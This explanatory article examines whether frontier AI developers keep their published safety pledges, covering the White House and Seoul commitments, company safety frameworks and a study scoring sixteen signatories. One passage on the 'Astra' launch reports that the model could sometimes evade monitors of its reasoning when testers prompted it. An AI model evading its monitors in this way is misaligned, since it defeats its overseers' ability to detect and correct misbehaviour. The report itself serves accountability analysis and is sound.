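# How to tell whether AI developers keep, break or quietly weaken their safety pledges

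## What AI developers have promised, and the ways a promise can fail

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Since 2023 these companies have published pledges about how they will test such models for dangerous abilities, how they will protect them from theft and misuse, and when they will hold a model back. The pledges began as voluntary commitments, though several legislatures have since built on them. Some are specific enough that anyone could tell when a company broke them, while others are so loose that it is hard to imagine what would break them. A company can also turn a specific pledge into a loose one by rewriting it.

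### Three kinds of pledge

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The companies promised to red-team their models, or attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, find ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report with each significant new release. They also made two broader commitments, to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

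The two texts of these promises differ in which models they cover. In the July text, which OpenAI posted on its site, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The September 2023 text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced model. Read literally, the July wording lets a company that trails the leaders keep releasing models without having to report on any of them, whereas the September wording requires a report each time the company surpasses its own best model.

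The commitments also left a gap between finding a danger and acting on it. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to make its weights public. A company could find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

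The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, partly closed that gap. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a safety framework, or policy on severe risks, before the next summit in France in early 2025. The framework would set the threshold at which a severe risk, unless reduced, became intolerable. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below that threshold. This promise was much stronger than anything in the White House list, but the companies themselves would set the thresholds, with input from governments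 "as appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise and said regulation would have to accompany it.

Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) signed in February 2025, as the news service MLex (2025) reported a few days before the French summit. Some signatories then missed the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

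The companies' own safety frameworks are the third kind of pledge, and the earliest predates the Seoul text. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents hold most of the promises that are precise enough to test, though they differ a good deal. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

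Governments still seek joint pledges. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the Trump administration, promising internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

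### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule. If a model becomes capable of a specified harm, the developer must have stronger protections in place before going further. OpenAI's rule on biological weapons, as METR quotes it, is a fairly simple example.

The rule starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. OpenAI evaluates each new model against that description. A developer can do this with an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the testers compare how far each group gets. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has to add safeguards, such as filters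 that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI has to add safeguards while the model is still in development, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

The evaluation step has proved harder than the scheme suggests. In the post announcing the third version of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were already available. The company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI had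 a similar difficulty in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its coming model Astra. That conclusion is a judgement, and two honest teams could reach it at different times from the same data.

So it matters who does the judging, and mostly the company does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that follows from it. The officer also settles questions of interpretation and receives reports of noncompliance by the company. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust,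 a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

There are some checks on this. Staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and can send the report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. About once a year, Anthropic is to commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were good. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic can still change the rule itself, but it has to publish the new version by the date it takes effect and record the differences in its own changelog.

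### Why companies promise, and why competition gets in the way

AI developers have several reasons to make public pledges, even though critics can use those pledges against them. One is public trust. The companies that signed the White House commitments accepted that thorough red-teaming was essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI". Anthropic gave other reasons when it looked back on its first RSP. It wanted a rule that would make its growing staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and compete to improve on it, and that governments would eventually turn such policies into law.

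Anthropic says a fair amount of this worked. The company built better filters against weapons-related requests because its own policy required them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same principles. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own work, but anyone can read the rival frameworks and the laws. Developers may also make voluntary pledges so that legislation looks unnecessary. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

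Competition gives developers a reason to abandon a pledge when keeping it would slow them down. If one developer stops to build safeguards, its rivals can continue and may take its customers and researchers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the original RSP as promising to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level. When Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace for everybody, though it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument has some force, but every developer can make it, and if they all rely on it, none will keep a pause commitment when pausing would put them at a disadvantage.

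A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI replaced its promise not to release any model above "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. The company would now consider releasing "high risk" models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. The second condition is a competitor clause, which makes a developer's obligations depend on what other developers do. Such a clause can also add an obligation. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

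### Falsifiable and verifiable commitments

A commitment is falsifiable if some describable event would count as breaking it. The White House promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" fails this test, because a company with two researchers on the subject and a company with two hundred can both claim to have kept it. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months passes, because going seven months without publishing one would break it.

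A commitment is verifiable if it is falsifiable and people outside the company can get the evidence that shows whether it was kept. The Risk Report schedule qualifies because anyone can check the website, but many precise promises do not. Anthropic's early testing rules called for using 1% of computing power on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Using half a percent would have clearly broken the rule, but outsiders could not have found out because the records of how Anthropic used its computers stayed inside the company. The current rule that at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report is also precise, but only insiders can check how many received it.

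Precision can therefore give a false sense of security. A figure such as 1% helps staff who want to hold their managers to something, but the public can't check it unless an auditor, a regulator or a leak supplies the records. Journalists sometimes uncover the information instead. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Without that report, the public would have had little reason to doubt that the arrangement was working.

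### Five ways a promise can fail

A company can break a pledge or change it to require less. In either case, outsiders may or may not notice. The three examples marked "invented" are hypothetical.

| What happens | Illustration | Quiet erosion? |
|---|---|---|
| A breach that outsiders see | Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework, and METR lists it among those that had not | No |
| A breach that outsiders do not see | A company spends 0.5% of compute on tests for which it promised 1% (invented) | No |
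| An announced revision | OpenAI publishes new release rules in April 2025, as Fortune reported | No |
| An unannounced revision | A company deletes its 1% rule and leaves the deletion out of the changelog (invented) | Yes |
| Unchanged words, applied more loosely | A company accepts as "sufficiently minimized" a risk it would have refused a year earlier (invented) | Yes |

Quiet erosion is the weakening of a pledge with no event that outsiders would notice. It differs from a hidden breach, in which a company secretly breaks a pledge that remains at full strength. If a company secretly broke a pledge about computing power, for example, its compute records would reveal the breach. After quiet erosion, the same records might show nothing wrong, because the company's conduct would match the pledge as it now words or interprets it. To detect the erosion, an investigator would need the old wording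 or evidence of how the company used to apply it.

A pledge can also lapse, which is another form of quiet erosion if nobody announces it. The White House commitments of 2023 were to stay in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but they do not specify whose regulations would count. A company could decide that a single state's law had ended its obligations, and the commitments did not require it to tell anyone.

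Announcing a revision does not make it harmless. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, but the change was still large. An announcement can also be incomplete. A company may explain the main change to a framework but leave a smaller cut out of the changelog, so that the new version contains both an announced and an unannounced revision.

It is hard to say how often developers quietly weaken their pledges, because they don't announce it. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) reported that an outside review had found that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. Any count of such changes will lean towards companies that keep good records. Anthropic posts a redline, a copy with every altered word marked, beside each recent version of its policy, so a critic can go through its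 retreats line by line. If a developer overwrote the old page instead, the critic would first have to find and save the earlier text.

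## Testing whether a pledge could be seen to be broken

Before comparing a company's conduct with its pledge, an outsider has to work out what the pledge requires. This is seldom easy, because companies mix duties with hopes, put exceptions in appendices, and often don't say who decides whether they have done enough. It helps to ask the same eight questions of every pledge and write down the answers, noting any question the pledge leaves unanswered.

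### Eight questions

1. Who must act? A company can break a promise, but "the industry" can't. In its current policy Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for all developers, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. Only its own plans are pledges.
2. What must they do? The verb usually answers this. Somebody could witness a company publishing, testing or halting. Nobody can witness it striving or prioritising.
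3. What triggers the duty? It may be a date, a product release or a finding about a model. If the company makes the finding in private, outsiders won't know that the duty has begun.
4. By when must they do it? Without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can say that it is still working on it.
5. To what measure? This may be a number, a list of required contents, or a standard such as "adequate".
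6. With what exceptions? These often sit some distance from the promise. The competitor clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has conditions of its own. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.
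7. Who decides whether the company has met the duty?
8. What evidence will outsiders see?

The last step is to complete the sentence "The company will have broken this pledge if ...". A pledge is falsifiable only if some event would complete that sentence, and verifiable only if outsiders could learn of the event.

### How one blank spoils a pledge

A pledge can answer nearly all of these questions and still be impossible to test from outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal rule of this kind. If the company's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has an actor, an action, a trigger and a deadline.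 But OpenAI did not promise to publish a log of alarms and responses, so only insiders would know if a team took three hours to deal with an alarm.

The weak point can instead be the event that triggers the pledge. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. The limit is clear, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so the company could make it late, or never, without missing a deadline.

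A pledge to provide a percentage of something is hard to check if nobody knows what the percentage is of. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", as quoted by Fortune (2024). The promise included no unit for compute (processing power) and no definition of "secured". Chips already running in a data centre presumably counted, but chips on order may or may not have.

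The pledge was just as loose about timing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips. Over four years they would supply 400,000 chip-years, and the team's 20% would be 80,000. OpenAI could have met the pledge by giving the team 20,000 chips from the start, or by giving it none for three years and 80,000 in the fourth. If it planned to deliver late, nobody could have called the pledge broken before the final year. The words "to date" also meant that the 20% was measured against the compute OpenAI had secured as of 2023. If OpenAI's total compute then grew tenfold, the team's share would shrink to 2% of the total.

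### What could count as evidence

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote about this kind of problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* three years before OpenAI made the promise, when several of them worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI developers had published plenty of ethical principles, but that outsiders were poorly placed to tell whether the developers followed them. They pointed out that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, norms and institutions around it, rather than its publicity about safety.

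Their remedy was for developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and argument. They accepted that evidence might only make a claim more or less likely, and that some claims would always be easier to support than others. Their examples range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests. An auditor could check the first against records of who used which data, but it is hard to think of records that would settle the second.

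Brundage and colleagues grouped the possible sources of evidence into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional tools include outside audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who find flaws, and incident sharing between companies. For a safety pledge, audits probably matter most. An auditor with access to confidential records could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and ran them before the release, without publishing anything a rival or an attacker could use. They wanted auditors to have strong professional and reputational reasons to tell the truth, and noted that somebody would have to pay the auditors.

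Among the software tools, audit trails would help most with promises about procedure. An audit trail is a log of the steps people took to build and run a system. It could show that a test finished two days after a launch, or that somebody lowered the pass mark after the results came in. Encrypted computation might let an auditor test a model without the company handing it over. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, could eventually provide evidence about whether a model has dangerous aims. The paper warns, however, that a clear but misleading explanation could produce "unjustified trust".

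Hardware tools could help outsiders check two kinds of pledge that are otherwise very hard to check. One is a promise about computing power. In 2020 developers had no common standard for measuring how much computing power a project used, and Brundage and colleagues proposed that at least one laboratory account for a single project in great detail to see whether a standard was feasible. With good accounts, an auditor could check a 20% promise. The auditor could also notice that a company had far more computing power than its reported projects used, which would be useful if the company claimed to have paused a training run.

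The other is a promise to protect a model's weights. Security features built into a chip might one day guarantee that a model never leaves it. A related technique, remote attestation, lets a machine produce a cryptographic signature showing which version of a program it is running. In principle, a company could use something similar to show that the model it sells is the one it tested.

The authors added that employees can better hold their company accountable if they know how it divides up its computing power. OpenAI's promise supports this. The public's information about whether it was kept came from half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who told Fortune that the team never got the 20% it was promised.

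### Six pledges, field by field

The White House row uses the wording of September 2023, and the OpenAI compute row uses the promise as Fortune quoted it.

| Who promised what | Action | Trigger and deadline | Measure | Exceptions | Who decides | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House signatories, 2023: red-teaming | Develop a programme of internal and external attacks on new models | A major release of a model stronger than the company's own best; no explicit deadline | "Significant attention" to listed dangers | Dangers that are not relevant to the model | The company | A report on each significant release, without details too risky to disclose |
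| OpenAI, 2023: compute for alignment | Commit a share of its compute | The announcement; four years | 20% of compute "secured to date", with no unit | None stated | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Seoul signatories, 2024: safety framework | Publish one | Signing; the French summit of February 2025 | Must set thresholds for intolerable risk, which the company chooses | Unclear for firms that signed days before the summit | Anyone, as to the date | The document, or its absence |
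| OpenAI, 2025: limits on release | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A model reaches the High threshold; before deployment | "Sufficiently" | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones | An internal group advises and OpenAI's leadership decides | Test results, reasons and safeguards, with possible redactions |
| Anthropic, 2026: Risk Reports | Publish one | The calendar; every 3 to 6 months | A list of required contents | Redactions, which Anthropic must disclose | Anyone, as to the date; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, as to adequacy | The public version |
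| Anthropic, 2026: pausing | "Strongly consider" it | None | None | None | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

Anybody could notice if a company broke the Seoul pledge or the Risk Report pledge by failing to publish the document on time, and several Seoul signatories did miss the deadline. The other parts of these pledges are harder to check. Anthropic must cover all its publicly deployed models in a Risk Report, but it must cover internal models only if it has determined that they could pose certain risks well beyond those in earlier reports. The internal models it must cover include, at a minimum, any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An outsider can see whether a report came out on time, but not whether it left out an internal model that it should have covered.

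The red-teaming pledge rules out only gross failure. A company that released a new flagship model without any outside red-teaming would be in breach, but one that had two contractors test the model for an afternoon might not be. The White House text calls for a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" programme, which suggests more testing than that, though it sets no minimum. It also does not expressly require companies to finish the work before release. Elsewhere it calls for reports on adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", so the companies presumably meant to test first, but a company that tested afterwards could still argue that it had kept to the letter of the pledge.

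OpenAI would plainly break its release rule if it found that a model had reached the High threshold and deployed it with no safeguards. A breach would be harder to establish if the safeguards were merely imperfect. OpenAI defines the harm it has in mind (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but not how unlikely that harm must become before the risk is small enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the rule, describes the new requirements as stronger. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". They could both be right, since the rule could require more of OpenAI's staff without making compliance any easier for outsiders to check.

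An outsider could not describe an event that would break Anthropic's statement about pausing, because the company would break it only by failing to consider a pause or by considering one only weakly. Anthropic has not presented the statement as a strict duty. It explained in its update log that a revision in April 2026 was meant to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The statement is best read as a permission the company has given itself, and it should be given no weight as a restraint.

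### Checkable promises and important ones

The pledges that did best in the table are procedural, meaning that the company promises to take a step, such as publishing a report, consulting a board or appointing an officer. These are far easier to check than substantive pledges, which promise a result, such as keeping the risk from a model below some level. But people outside the company care mostly about results.

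A company can keep its safety pledges and still put people in serious danger. Anthropic would keep its promise to report if it published a Risk Report on time, concluded in it that its models pose a serious danger, explained why it thinks the benefits justify that danger, and carried on. The policy allows for something like this, because Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given what rival models already pose. A company that published a week late because its staff were fixing a dangerous flaw, on the other hand, would have broken a promise but made people safer.

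Headcounts have the same weakness. Even if an auditor confirmed that 200 Anthropic employees had received the unredacted report, the count wouldn't show whether any of them had found a mistake in it or whether anybody had listened to those who did.

Brundage and colleagues saw their whole approach as limited because a system's narrow properties are easier to verify than its general ones, which usually matter more to society. For example, a company can measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests, but whether the model is safe depends on requests nobody has thought of, who has access to it, and what else those people can get hold of.

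Procedural pledges are still worth having. A Risk Report gives critics specific claims to dispute, and a company that has to write down its reasons every few months will find it harder to hide a poor decision. But publishing reports on time is more evidence about a company's discipline than about its models, so an outsider who counts all kept promises equally will give too much credit for paperwork.

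### The case for leaving things to judgement

Developers should not necessarily replace every vague word with a number. Anthropic tried something close to that and gave up parts of it, for reasons that are worth considering even though they also serve the company's interests.

Anthropic's first policy required full evaluations every three months. The company found that this schedule led staff to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, so in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. The same revision dropped a requirement for a fixed safety margin between current models and a dangerous level of ability, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or flag a harmless model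 as dangerous, and because its most accurate tests changed too fast for the board to approve each one.

These drawbacks are real. A fixed test also gives a company a target to aim at, and a model can pass it without being safe. But the company deciding that a rule is too rigid is also the one the rule restrains. Anthropic could have kept some fixed minimum alongside the more flexible judgement, as it did for the frequency of testing.

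Even a numerical threshold requires judgement. Anthropic has a capability threshold for models that automate research, and one way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. Somebody still has to estimate the normal rate and judge whether it is "plausible" that automated research caused much of the doubling. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

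Honesty is another argument for leaving a decision to the company's judgement. When Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be open about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That seems right, because a company that admits it will use its judgement misleads people less than one with a firm rule it would abandon under pressure. But relying on judgement also restrains the company less, and GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

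### Making a judgement checkable

Outsiders can't measure whether a risk is "sufficiently" small, but they can often examine how a company reached that view. This works best when the company explains its reasons in enough detail for others to challenge them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already set out a claim that a system is safe, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two, and a regulator looks for weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues drew on that practice, which breaks a large, vague claim into smaller ones that people can test.

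OpenAI's framework partly does this. It lists claims that could support a release, including that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its refusals. If OpenAI relied on that claim, an outside researcher could refute it by finding a reliable jailbreak, without having to settle what "sufficiently" means. OpenAI might answer that its monitoring would have caught the user in time, which is also a definite claim but harder for an outsider to test.

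Under the framework, staff also choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a threshold it should meet. Those thresholds would give the word "sufficiently" a specific meaning. OpenAI promises to publish its test results, its reasoning and information about its safeguards, but its list of public disclosures does not mention the thresholds. Publishing them would make a good part of its most important pledge falsifiable.

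The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed the difference this would make. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a fairly candid summary of the launch. OpenAI had isolated its systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. The company also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to try. But the overview doesn't give a limit, so a reader can't tell how many flags would have stopped the release.

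Naming the people who decide also helps, because it tells outsiders whom to question and makes it harder to leave nobody responsible for a decision. Anthropic gives the final say to two officers. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but "OpenAI Leadership" can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can usually obtain a summary of the group's recommendations on safeguards, but the public has no right to one. If the leadership overruled the group, employees could find out, while everyone else would depend on what OpenAI chose to include in its published reasons.

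That dependence is the main argument for outside review. GovAI valued Anthropic's Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers in some cases, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announced that four organisations would examine the company's work from the inside. Outside reviewers still have to make judgements, but they have seen the unpublished evidence and did not build the model.

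Published reasons become more useful as they accumulate. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to revisit certain decisions it has made since the last report to use models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. Outsiders can review any company's past decisions in the same way if it publishes its reasons. If a developer holds back one model because testers broke its safeguards too often, and later releases an equally dangerous one whose safeguards fail just as often, critics can ask what changed. They can ask this without a definition of "sufficient" because the company explained its first decision.

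## Comparing conduct with pledges from public evidence

Once outsiders have worked out what event would break a pledge, they need to find out whether it happened. Most of them have to rely on the company's published safety framework, blog posts, research papers and system cards, which are reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with their models. A few evaluators now work inside the companies and see more, but they can't make all of it public.

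Comparing conduct with a pledge is mostly clerical work. An outside reviewer saves a copy of the pledge as it was worded at the time of the conduct, because a later version may be easier to satisfy. The reviewer then lists what would be public if the company had kept the pledge, such as a report or a named officer, and searches for each item. The evidence may show that the company kept or broke the pledge, but often it shows neither, and that result is easy to misreport as a breach.

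### When silence is evidence

A company that promised to publish a safety framework by a certain date, and didn't, has broken its promise, even if it did careful work in private. But most pledges commit a company to do something without requiring it to tell anyone. In those cases, silence counts against the company only to the extent that it would have said so if it had kept the pledge.

A company's silence about a pledge is stronger evidence that it hasn't kept the pledge when companies that do keep it usually say so. The White House promise to run a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a company has a 70% chance of running such a programme, and assumes that companies without one never claim to have one. If only one in five companies with a programme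 would mention it publicly, silence should lower the estimate to about 65%. If 19 in 20 would mention it, silence should lower the estimate to about 10%.

It helps to ask why a company would keep quiet. Describing how it guards its model weights might help a thief, but it makes no sense to hide a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws, because nobody will try to claim a reward they haven't heard of.

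The opposite mistake is to accept a company's own statement as proof. If a company says on its website that it restricts access to its model weights, that is some evidence that it does, since a false statement could embarrass it later. But an outsider usually can't check the claim.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The most thorough check of this kind covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

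The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers wrote their own criteria. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They then decided what evidence would earn credit for each indicator. For empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

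The researchers accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses. They gathered the main documents by hand and reviewed others found by an AI search service. Two of them, working separately, then scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group discussed the disagreements.

The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which the paper describes as substantial. This is less impressive than it sounds because the companies earned roughly half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording, which seems fair. If two people with the same rubric and documents disagree on a quarter of the scores, the companies could plausibly have disagreed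 about what they were promising.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | A detail behind the average |
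|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | Eight companies made no audio or image models and received full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering safety teams |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
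| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Nobody earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives two averages for protecting model weights. The abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies at zero but the table of scores gives full marks. The average is 17% if Palantir scores zero, and 22.9% if it scores 100%, which leaves ten companies at zero. The result is poor either way, but anyone who quotes the 17% should know that it depends on one company's score.

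### What the scores measure

A company could score zero in this study without having broken its word. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no relevant document or when the one they found had too little detail. They pointed out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without leaving any public evidence. They also accepted that fully disclosing how model weights are secured could weaken that security. Readers therefore can't tell from Nvidia's zero on model weights whether the company left them unprotected or didn't describe how it protected them.

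Some of the zeros probably reflect a poor match between the promise and the company. The same eight commitments applied to all the signatories, including some that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. The researchers thought this uniform design was a mistake.

Still, the zeros on weight security are some evidence. At least one company earned each of the three points, so companies can say something about protecting weights without revealing much. OpenAI and Microsoft both said that they kept a secure research environment and controlled who had access. A company that had done the same could easily have published a similar sentence, so total silence is somewhat suspicious.

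The points that companies did earn can also mislead. All 16 got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. This gave every company the same baseline, but it also means a company can score highly despite quite a lot of bad behaviour.

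Leaving out press reports had a similar effect. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research even though Fortune had reported on the company's unmet compute promise months before the cut-off. The rule was fair to the companies, since each of them controlled the evidence against it. For the same reason, the study could not detect a company whose conduct was worse than its publications suggested.

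The overall score also counts commitments with more indicators more heavily. Public reporting is worth seven points and protecting model weights only three, although a theft of weights could do more harm than a thin report. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls slightly, from 53% to 49%, and OpenAI still comes first.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also did better than the eight that followed. Wang and colleagues suggested that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Large developers may also publish more about everything, or the White House may have written the commitments with those companies in mind. The study can't separate these explanations or show whether any company behaved differently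 because it had signed.

A reporter can get some of the missing information by asking for it. Wang and colleagues recount that Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories what they had done a year after they made their commitments, and six replied. She found more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than of information sharing or public reporting, and Wang and colleagues later found much the same. But companies can describe their own conduct generously. Salesforce had cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI systems, and Meta had counted its public documents as information sharing. The researchers gave neither company credit for these claims. They recommended that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they had done about each part of it. They pointed to Anthropic's existing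 web page, which set its commitments beside its actions, as an example.

### Grading a company's safety as a whole

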